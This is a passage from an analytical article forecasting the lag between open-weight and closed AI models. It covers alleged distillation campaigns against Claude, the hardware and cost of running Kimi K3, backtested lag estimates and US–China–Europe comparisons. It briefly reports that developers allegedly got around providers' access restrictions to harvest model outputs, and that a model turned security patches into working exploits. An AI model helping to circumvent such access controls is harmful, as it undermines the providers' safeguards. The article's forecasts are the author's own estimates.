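Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

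Anthropic also claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on this extraction, but doesn't measure the effect in the post. Outsiders can't check the account data. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and progress from copying would be easier to reconcile with those limits than progress from Chinese engineering.

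The only quantity available is the volume of text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much text could clearly improve a model, since the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of training.

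Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share negligible. On the same assumption, that share is 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to smaller models. So the volume alone doesn't rule out an effect, although some of DeepSeek's alleged requests had little to do with reasoning.

### The case that distillation explains most of the catch-up

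Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. R1's reasoning, for example, transferred well to a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9 per cent. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method.

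The lag formula converts this guess into months. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, so their gain of 6× a year is a rough estimate of progress without distillation. At that rate, a ratio of 11 implies a lag of 16 months. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a further factor of three to five, the remaining ratio is 2.2 to 3.7, and the lag falls to between 5 and 9 months. This matches the measured lag, and it would mean that distillation shortens the lag by 7 to 11 months.

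The calculation probably overstates the effect of distillation. It applies the saving to the whole model, while the alleged campaigns concentrated on a few skills. It also assumes that closed developers don't get the same saving, although Anthropic says leading companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. Excluding distilled models also seems to matter little, since Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included them, according to the MIRI post.

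### The case that it explains little

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that other models' answers mainly help a model get started on a new kind of problem. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In that phase the model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers don't help. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any example reasoning to start from, and this worked, though less efficiently.

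Lambert makes a similar argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open training sets have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better.

The release dates also limit what distillation can explain. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have distilled it into K3, yet K3 scored only three points below it on the Intelligence Index of the time. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* concludes that distillation alone can't account for such a narrow gap. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier closed models,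 so the dates rule out only the newest ones as sources.

Comparing the developers is more informative. If answers from Claude were the main cause of the short lag, the company that collected the most should be closest to the frontier. MiniMax allegedly collected more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but the open models that led the ECI between January and May 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic's post doesn't accuse Z.ai. The comparison leaves out traffic that Anthropic didn't detect and answers from other companies' models, so it is stronger evidence against Claude's answers being the main cause than against distillation in general.

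Distillation probably shortens the lag by a few months, well short of the 7 to 11 months in the calculation above. If it halves the compute a follower needs, losing it would add three months to the lag at a gain of 16× a year. How long that loss lasted would depend on whether open developers could replace the data. Beren expects them to hire experts in China to write it, since American companies already spend heavily on expert-written data. Interconnect (a separate newsletter from Interconnects) gives a less optimistic view, quoting a Chinese team that had tried domestic data suppliers and found the quality poor.

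### The open developers' own compute

Open developers are also catching up by using more training compute. DeepSeek used 3.3e24 FLOP for V3 and 9.7e24 for V4-Pro sixteen months later, growth of 2.2× a year. Moonshot's training compute has probably grown faster. If it trained Kimi K3 on about 20 tokens per total parameter, like the large open models with published token counts, K3 took about 3.5e25 FLOP. That is six times as much as K2.5 and more than half of Epoch's figure for GPT-5. A gain of 16× a year from better methods would have amounted to a factor of 3.6 in the six months between K2.5 and K3, so the extra compute may have contributed more.

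The training compute of OpenAI's main models grew slowly. Epoch's estimates rise from 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o to 6.6e25 for GPT-5 fifteen months later, or 1.6-fold a year. This helps explain why OpenAI's model had used about 11 times as much compute as the open model both when DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o and when K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5. If that ratio and the rate of efficiency gains stay constant, the lag does too, which is roughly what the measurements show.

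This explanation is the least certain to last. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The closed developers could therefore widen the ratio quickly by putting more of their compute into single training runs.

### Signs that the lag is about to lengthen

At a gain of 16× a year, each doubling of the ratio of closed to open models' compute adds three months to the lag. If closed models returned to their long-term growth of four- to fivefold a year and open ones continued at DeepSeek's 2.2-fold, the ratio would double every year. The ratio is worth recalculating whenever an open model matches a closed one. A single high value may only mean that the closed model used compute inefficiently, as Grok 3 did, but two or three consecutive matches at a ratio above 20 would be a warning that the lag may grow. Epoch AI expects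 that the gap could widen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building very large data centres while export controls limit Chinese access to chips.

Anthropic says it is trying to block distillation by improving detection, checking accounts more strictly and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Interconnects doubts that any company can stop distillation completely while it sells access to its best models. If the measures work and distillation matters, new open models should fall behind first in tool use and coding by agents, the skills the alleged campaigns targeted. They should keep up better in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. An equal slowdown in both areas would suggest another cause, such as compute. The effect would take months to appear, because developers can still train on the answers they have already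 collected and on the output of strong open models.

**Gains from private data and reinforcement learning.** Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts at tasks. A follower can't take those attempts from another model, so it has to build the tasks and run the attempts itself. The usual compute estimates mostly leave out reinforcement learning. MIRI's author assumes that it uses less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models, which may stop being true. If closed developers shift more of their compute to reinforcement learning, the measured ratio could stay at 11 while the real one grows.

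The lag would then lengthen first on private tests and in new fields. Lambert mentions CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. If they take longer to match the next new kind of closed model, open developers have probably lost access to something they could once copy.

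## How to work out who can run a large open model

The lag measured so far ends when an open model's weights go online, but a user also needs hardware with enough memory to run the model. Kimi K3 takes up almost fifty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, and the total size of the largest open models has more than doubled per year. Someone who rents access from a hosting company can use a large open model right away, while someone with a single graphics card has to wait for a much smaller model of equal ability.

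### The memory rule

memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

K3 stores most of its parameters in the MXFP4 format, which uses four bits per parameter plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. The scaling factors add a quarter of a bit per parameter, so K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 1.49 trillion bytes, or about 1.49 terabytes. The published files take up about 1.56 terabytes because they mix MXFP4 with 16-bit numbers, according to a user's notes on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. About 50 billion 16-bit parameters, under 2 per cent of the total, would account for the difference.

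Applying this rule to active parameters instead of total parameters greatly underestimates the memory a model needs. K3's 104 billion active parameters would take up only 55 gigabytes, which would fit on a single data-centre processor.

Working memory holds what the model has computed about the text so far, and each user's text needs its own. In most models, every layer stores more with each token. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers do this, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, which is widely used software for serving open models. If each of the 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token at two bytes each, as in DeepSeek-V3's design, a text of a million tokens takes 24 × 576 × 2 × 1 million bytes, or about 28 gigabytes. If all 93 layers worked that way, it would take about 107 gigabytes.

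### Processors, servers and cost for Kimi K3

The simplest setup is one server with eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X processors. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 0.74 terabytes after loading K3. That is enough to process at most about 25 texts of a million tokens each at once, and fewer in practice because the serving software also uses memory. The vLLM project describes K3 as barely fitting on such a server.

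Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1.54 terabytes of memory, just less than the size of K3's files, so running K3 on B200s takes sixteen. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficient use, according to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. The table assumes $50,000 for each data-centre processor.

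| Hardware | Memory | Can it run K3? | Approximate cost of the processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | No, it holds 2 per cent of the files | under $2,500 |
| 8 B200 | 1.54 TB | No, slightly too small | $400,000 |
| 8 B300 | 2.30 TB | Yes, with limited room for users | $400,000 |
| 16 B200 | 3.07 TB | Yes | $800,000 |
| 64 B300 | 18.4 TB | Yes, for many users | $3.2 million |

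The network, electricity, staff and the rest of the server cost extra, so a firm should expect to pay at least half a million dollars for the smallest setup.

So far, growing model size has shut out individuals much more than firms. Server memory has risen 3.6-fold since the eight-H100 machines of 2023, and storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the space a model needs. A firm that buys the newest server can therefore still load the largest open model. The RTX 5090, by contrast, has only a third more memory than the RTX 4090. The central projection is that the largest open model will have 9 trillion parameters at the end of 2028. At 4.25 bits per parameter, it would need 4.8 terabytes, or three of today's B300 servers.

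### Why active parameters govern speed and price

A server reads only the active parameters for each token. K3 uses one in 27 of its parameters, so it runs much faster than a dense model of the same size would. The investor Tunguz found that a model with 118 billion total and 8 billion active parameters wrote as fast on a laptop as one with 26 billion in total. But the larger model needs more than four times the memory at the same number of bits per parameter.

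The price per token also depends on how many users share the hardware. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300 processors. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, that user would pay about $190 per million tokens. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and K3 checks them together, raises the speed to 370 tokens a second and lowers the cost to $60.

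Sharing the hardware among many users saves far more. With that setup, LMSYS (2026), the group behind a rival serving program, reached 2,633 tokens a second per processor, or about $0.50 per million tokens. That count may include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, which are slower to produce. Moonshot's launch price was $15 per million output tokens, according to Northflank (2026), so a busy host can charge far less than a lone user would pay to run K3.

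A firm can use this to estimate whether its own server would pay off. A $500,000 server used for four years costs $125,000 a year, which would buy 8.3 billion output tokens from Moonshot. The server would have to produce about 260 tokens a second, day and night, to break even on the hardware alone. Heavy users can manage that. The payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73 per cent by serving open models itself, as @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports.

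Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year, while the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of three to eighteen.

### What quantization and smaller siblings save and lose

Storing parameters with fewer bits saves memory and speeds up the model, because the server has less data to read. Moonshot trained K3 for four-bit storage from the fine-tuning stage onward, so its four-bit files are the original model, not a compressed copy.

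Compressing Kimi K3 further loses precision. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a version that runs on eight H200 processors with 1.13 terabytes of memory in total. By the memory rule, this version's parameters take up about 875 gigabytes. The developers' measure of error rises from 0.04 at four bits per parameter to 0.18 at three and 0.45 at two. It measures error in the stored numbers, not how many more tasks the model would fail. Users would need to test that on their own work before relying on a compressed version.

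The alternative is a smaller model from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 comes in versions with 2.4 trillion and 27 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the smaller one takes up 14 gigabytes, so it easily fits on a gaming graphics card. It scores well for its size on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but can store far fewer facts. Under Li's revised formula for knowledge probes, a model with 1/89 of the parameters would have a share of correct answers about 31 percentage points lower. The smaller model is therefore a poor substitute for the larger one in work that depends on recalling obscure facts.

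### The best model on one server and on one processor

In September 2026, Mozilla used the Intelligence Index to compare open models by the hardware they need. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one processor scored 40, 23 points below. The top score is therefore about 63, and it appears to belong to the leading closed model, which Mozilla puts three points ahead of the best open model. Limiting the choice to one server lowers the best open score by about 7 points, and limiting it to one processor lowers it by about 20.

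The single-server figure depends on which server a firm has. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla lists K3 as needing 64 or more processors, but vLLM runs it on eight B300s. A firm with an eight-B300 server therefore isn't limited to a model that scores 52.6.

These gaps can be converted roughly into months. Mozilla's chief technology officer says the best open models scored 22 in spring 2025 and 54 a year later, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). If the scores are comparable and rose steadily from one April to the next, open models passed 40 in early November 2025 and 52.6 at the end of March 2026. By this estimate, the best single-server model was about five months behind the best open model on 1 September, and the best single-processor model was about ten months behind. Either figure could be off by a couple of months,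 because scores rise in jumps.

A model that runs on "one processor" may also need far more memory than a gaming card has. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. It fits on one B300 processor but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what an RTX 5090 gaming card has.

### How long consumer hardware takes

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters, released on 29 July 2025, scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. The first closed model in Epoch's table to reach that score was OpenAI's o3-mini, released 180 days earlier. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

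Epoch AI had listed no update by late November 2026. Ahmad Osman gave a newer, less optimistic forecast in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). He predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on an RTX 5090 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release, and called this conservative.

Epoch measures its delay of 6 to 12 months from the closed frontier, so that figure already includes the lag of open models. Open models were about three and a half months behind at the time, so having to run on a graphics card added roughly 3 to 8 months. Mozilla's ten months and Osman's 18 both measure the delay from the best open model. Together, the three figures suggest that an individual is 6 to 12 months behind the best open model, and possibly 18.

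### The added delay for each kind of user

The delays below start when an open model that matches the capability becomes available. The figures given in weeks are judgments, since no one has measured them.

| User | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Someone who rents the model from a host | none |
| A state with a data centre | a few weeks |
| A firm with a new B300 server | a few weeks to three months |
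| A firm with an older server | about 5 months |
| An individual with one graphics card | 6 to 12 months, possibly 18 |

Renters may get a model before its weights are out, as with K3, which Moonshot offered as a service eleven days before releasing the weights. The published lags and prices come from hosted models, so they apply to renters without correction.

A state with a suitable data centre can start testing the model and setting up the service when the weights come out, because the serving software is often ready the same day, as vLLM was for K3. If it must buy processors first, the delay depends on its budget and on export rules, which differ by country.

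Firms often have trouble getting open models into regular use even when they have the hardware. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27 per cent named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 26 per cent security or compliance, and 23 per cent the complexity of deployment. Of those using open models, 51 per cent reached production, compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. According to @IT, the share reaching production with open models rises only from 53 per cent in small companies to 57 per cent in large ones, while the share for closed models rises from 54 to 73 per cent.

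An individual can keep most of a large model in ordinary computer memory, but it will run slowly. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GLM-5.2* assumes that GLM-5.2 would run at about 6 tokens a second at home, a twentieth of K3's speed for a single user on vLLM's hardware. A machine with eight RTX 5090s is faster and has 256 gigabytes of graphics memory, but it costs $20,000 to $25,000, according to syndicAI, which rents out hardware as an alternative.

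If open models take six months to match a new closed model, someone who rents hardware can run an equally capable model after six months. A firm with an older server can do so after about 11 months, and an individual with one graphics card after 12 to 18 months.

### When cheap hosting makes local hardware irrelevant

For most writing, programming and research, it doesn't matter who can run K3 at home if anyone can rent it for $15 per million tokens. Hosted open models are already heavily used. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were open. A forecast of when ordinary users will have a capability should therefore use the renter's delay.

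Prices can rise. From 16 August, DeepSeek charged 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output as before. Other companies can undercut a developer by hosting the same weights, but the licence may limit this. Moonshot AI requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to K3.

Hosting doesn't help users whose data must stay on their own machines. @IT reports that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and that companies there have continued to run downloaded model weights themselves. Hosting also requires an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases by phone without a signal, using a model small enough to run on the handset.

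A host can also cut users off. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut the model down for everyone, according to @IT. Users of a hosted open model can move to another host, unless an order covers every host they can reach. Only users who run their own copy on their own hardware can't be cut off by a host.

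People who want to change a model, or to use it without a host's filters and records, need control of the weights, which they can get by renting processors and loading the model themselves. At $5 per processor-hour, eight B300s cost $40 an hour. LMSYS trained K3 further in a 12-hour run and raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 43 to 77 per cent. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A forecast of misuse should therefore assume almost no hardware delay for anyone who can rent processors, and a delay of 6 to 12 months only for people who can't.

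## How to forecast the spread of a capability across developers and countries

Hardware delays a user only once someone has released the weights. A full forecast starts earlier, on the day a closed model first shows the capability, and has five steps:

1. Define the capability by a test that outsiders can run on any model, with a pass mark. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that a model's error falls smoothly with more compute while the ability to do a particular task can appear abruptly. The pass mark should therefore apply to the task itself where a test for it exists.
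2. Date the first appearance, normally the day outsiders could first use a closed model that passes.
3. Choose a distribution for the time until an open developer has a model that passes.
4. Multiply by the chance that at least one such developer publishes the weights.
5. Add the user's own delay, from nothing for someone who rents the model to 6 to 12 months for someone with one graphics card.

The third and fourth steps combine into

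chance of an open model by a given date = chance of release × chance that the lag is over by then

### A backtest on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its ECI score is 150 by definition. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the first open model to score at least 150 appears to be Kimi K2.6, with 151.6. It came out on 20 April 2026, 8.4 months after GPT-5.

Only GLM-5.1, from 7 April, could make the date earlier. It scores 149.94 in that table, but a later edition from Epoch AI gives it 150.67, which would put the first match at 243 days, or 8.0 months. Neither edition lists how users can get GLM-5.1, but Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* calls it the second-best open model when K2.6 came out. The two possible dates are only 13 days apart, so the choice between them barely affects the backtest.

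In October 2025, Epoch AI had just measured an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounds to three. A forecast made then from that average would have put this date in late November 2025, four and a half to five months too early. Even the top of the 90 per cent interval around the average, 5.3 months, would have put it in January 2026.

Part of the error comes from ties, which the average counts as matches. If Kimi K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5, the wait was 5.7 months, still longer than the interval allowed. The rest comes from using an average to predict a single case. Individual waits vary much more than their average does, as Epoch's scores for six leading closed models show:

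| Closed model | Available from | First open model to equal it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 4.0 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months |
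| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | probably Kimi K3 | 8.2 months |

The last row is an inference. GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 153. On 1 September, the best closed model's score was at least 161, and Mozilla put the best open model 5 points behind it. That puts the best open model at 156 or higher, so an open model had passed Gemini 3 Pro by then.

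The median wait is 7.7 months, about twice the average lag that Epoch AI reports. A forecaster in August 2025 would have known only the first three of these waits, plus the 14 months that open models took to match GPT-4. The median of these four is 5.8 months, which gives a forecast of late January 2026, more than two months too early. But the four waits run from 4 to 14 months, and the actual date falls within the range of dates they imply. Dividing Epoch's average gap of 7 points by its measured frontier pace of 14 points a year gives a wait of six months and a similar error.

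### How GPT-5's level reached other developers

Open developers weren't the only ones who needed time to catch up. In the later edition of the table from Epoch AI, other developers reached 150 in this order:

| Developer | First model with at least 150 | Time after GPT-5 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months | closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 months | closed |
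| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months | open |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8.0 months | closed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months | open |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 9.4 months | closed |

xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both from April 2026, fell just short of 150. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, took exactly as long as Z.ai. Being closed therefore says little about how fast a developer catches up.

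Three open developers, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, reached GPT-5's level or came within 0.3 points of it between 7 and 24 April. Once one open developer has a capability, others will probably have it within weeks, so the release of an open model with that capability rarely depends on a single company.

### A forecast for the level of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Raschka lists its score as 368 on version 1 of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The event to forecast is an open model scoring at least 368 on that version. The best open model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.

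Past waits suggest a lag of about seven months between closed and open models. The one comparable wait on the Progress Index itself was shorter. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro appears to be the first open model to pass it, 4.9 months later.

The size of the gap gives a second estimate. Closed models first reached 323 on 9 June and 368 on 9 November, so the frontier rose by at most 9 points a month. At that pace, open models would need at least three and a half months to gain 31 points, and users would then have to wait for a release. Moonshot has launched a new leading model about every three months this year. At that rate, its next two launches would come in late January and late April 2027.

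A median lag of 6.5 months, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 12, is consistent with both estimates.

**The chance of release.** Suppose Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all build such a model, and each has a 70 per cent chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³ = 97 per cent. But one event, such as an order from Beijing, could stop all three. If that has a 7 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one release falls to 0.97 × 0.93, or about 90 per cent. The 70 and 7 per cent figures are both judgments, and the 7 per cent matters more. If each company's chance of publishing were only 50 per cent, the result would still be 81 per cent.

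| Date | Chance that the lag is over | Chance of an open model at 368 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2027 | 15% | 14% |
| 9 May 2027 | 43% | 39% |
| 9 August 2027 | 75% | 68% |
| 9 November 2027 | 90% | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, which allows for a long tail of late dates. The chance of an open model passes 50 per cent in early June 2027.

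The delay depends on how the user gets access. Someone who rents the model could use it in June, or a couple of weeks earlier if the developer offers it as a service first. A firm with an older server would have an equally capable model around November 2027. For an individual with one graphics card, the middle estimate is a delay of seven months plus nine, which gives March 2028.

Adding the two ranges end to end gives 9.5 to 24 months for the individual, which is too wide because both delays are unlikely to be extreme at once. If they are independent, it is better to take the square root of the sum of their squared half-widths. With half-widths of about 4 months for the lag and 3 for the hardware, that gives √(16 + 9) = 5 months either side of the central estimate, or October 2027 to August 2028.

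Artificial Analysis may stop updating version 1 of the index before then, so the forecast should name a substitute now, such as the first open model that Epoch AI scores at least as high as Fable 5.2. A forecast about a specific skill, such as finding security flaws, should use lags measured on tests of that skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow security tests, which puts its lag between 5.0 and 8.5 months.

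### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a capability can spread quickly without the leaders losing their lead. Their model links the money a developer spends on training to the performance it gets:

performance = f(g(investment))

Here g turns dollars into computing operations, and f turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve g and better algorithms improve f. Pilz and colleagues call the combined result compute efficiency.

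When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, which benefits the leaders too (the performance effect). A small developer therefore reaches the level the leader had earlier, but by then the leader has moved on to a higher one.

The paper's cost figures show how strong the access effect can be. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. This roughly matches the underlying trends in chips and algorithms. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, costs fall 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's budget would wait about 28 months to afford the same capability.

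Open weights shorten that wait for everyone who doesn't need to train the model. The paper treats releasing weights as a separate route for spreading a capability, because it lets others skip the investment and can't be undone. Open-weight models took eight months to reach GPT-5's level.

The record supports the paper's main claim. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, even though older capabilities have spread widely. The gap between open and closed models stayed at about 8 points through the first five months of 2026, as expected if both groups gained equally from higher efficiency.

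Two of its predictions have been less accurate. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to widen their advantage by raising their investment faster than others, but the general lag hasn't clearly grown since 2024. They also treat compute as the main determinant of performance, while noting that it takes skilled researchers to use it well. That qualification matters a lot, because Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 of the compute of xAI's Grok 4 and passed it less than seven months after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, however.

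The leaders' advantage can also disappear where a task has a ceiling. The paper's example is reading handwritten digits, on which programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. If improvement beyond some level adds little, followers catch up for good, and it makes sense to forecast a single date. In competitive uses such as trading or attacking and defending computer systems, a slight lead may be worth a great deal, so a forecaster should also track the gap between leaders and followers.

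Pilz and colleagues recommend preparing defences against dangerous capabilities before they spread. A company with the best model could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Under the forecast above, defenders would have about seven months. The same approach may not work in biotechnology, they warn, because defence could be much harder than attack even with a better model.

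### China, the United States and Europe

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. That average is twice the one Epoch found for open models over much the same period. The two lags were at first based on different models, because many of the best open models of 2023 and 2024, such as Meta's Llama, weren't Chinese. Now that Chinese developers lead among open models, the two lags should be close.

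The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. scaling01 notes that a model rarely matches an earlier leader's score, so an analyst has to count from the leader just above it or just below it, or fit smooth lines to both groups. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first model above it, and 6.4 months behind GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder it beat. scaling01 prefers smooth lines, which avoid choosing between the two leaders but hide the jumps that determine when users get a model.

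A gap in per cent can't replace a lag in months, because the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the top US and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart and calls this near parity. But on the ECI, an 8-point gap is only about 5 per cent of the leader's score and equals more than six months of progress.

News reports can make a normal release look like a break in the trend. In July, Prothom Alo wrote that recent Chinese models had undermined a Western consensus that China was at least six months behind. But thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

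On 3 December 2026 the countries compared as follows:

| Source of the model | Best model | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| United States, closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | none |
| China, open | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| United States, open | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Europe, open | Mistral Large 4 | perhaps 11 months |

The first three rows come from Raschka, whose figures put the leading American open model 84 days behind the leading Chinese one. The strongest American models are closed, so this gap doesn't mean the United States is behind China in building models. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* had already found that no open model from an American company or from Mistral was as good as the top Chinese ones.

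The European figure is much rougher. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro. On an earlier version of that index, the best open models gained 32 points in a year. At that pace, the 21-point gap is about eight months, which brings the total lag to about eleven months when added to K3.1 Pro's three. But scores on the new version may rise at a different rate. An older measurement gives a somewhat shorter lag. Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, scored 135.4 on the ECI, about eight months after OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level.

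A lack of compute doesn't fully explain Europe's position. Mistral Large 4 probably took nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### Training a model and downloading one

Companies in any country with an internet connection could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so European companies could use a much better model than any European developer had trained. A forecast of who can use a capability should therefore start from the best open model anywhere, and a forecast of who can build it should start from the country's own developers.

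A country that only downloads models depends on others to keep releasing them. If the releases stopped, it would stay at the level of the last model it received, while the frontier would gain about 14 ECI points in a year. Countries that can train their own models could keep improving them, though more slowly if they had relied on methods or data from others. They can also decide which skills to include, such as cybersecurity, which a foreign developer may have left out.

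Some organisations can't use a foreign model even when it is free. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose employers ruled out Qwen and other Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. But Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. For an organisation that accepts only American open models, the December figures add three months to the forecast.

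### Flagships that stay closed or come out late

Developers publish weights when it suits their business, and they can later stop. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) describes openness as a shared strategy of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, which expect to gain more when other companies build on their models. Meta once followed a similar strategy with Llama. In April 2026 it switched to Muse Spark, its first fully closed model, citing concerns including other developers' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture.

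Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, offering it only as a service from 19 May 2026. That model scored 153.2 on the ECI when the best open model had 151.4. The first open model at its level was probably Kimi K3, whose weights came out 69 days later. Because a competitor matched Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's decision to keep it closed delayed open access to that level by about two months.

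Developers have also moved toward open weights. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to them in the summer of 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Short delays, like the one before K3's weights came out, matter less. Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure with those weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. These included software for communication between experts and for running agents at scale, which saves other developers work on their own models.

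If a developer keeps its flagship model closed, the forecast chance that it will release the capability openly goes down. The chance that any developer will do so should change only slightly, as long as at least two others at the same level are still publishing their models.

### The American debate and Chinese policy

The US government has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have targeted them using its supply chain powers, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Another plan would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped these efforts, but several of them had left by July 2026, when the idea of a ban returned.

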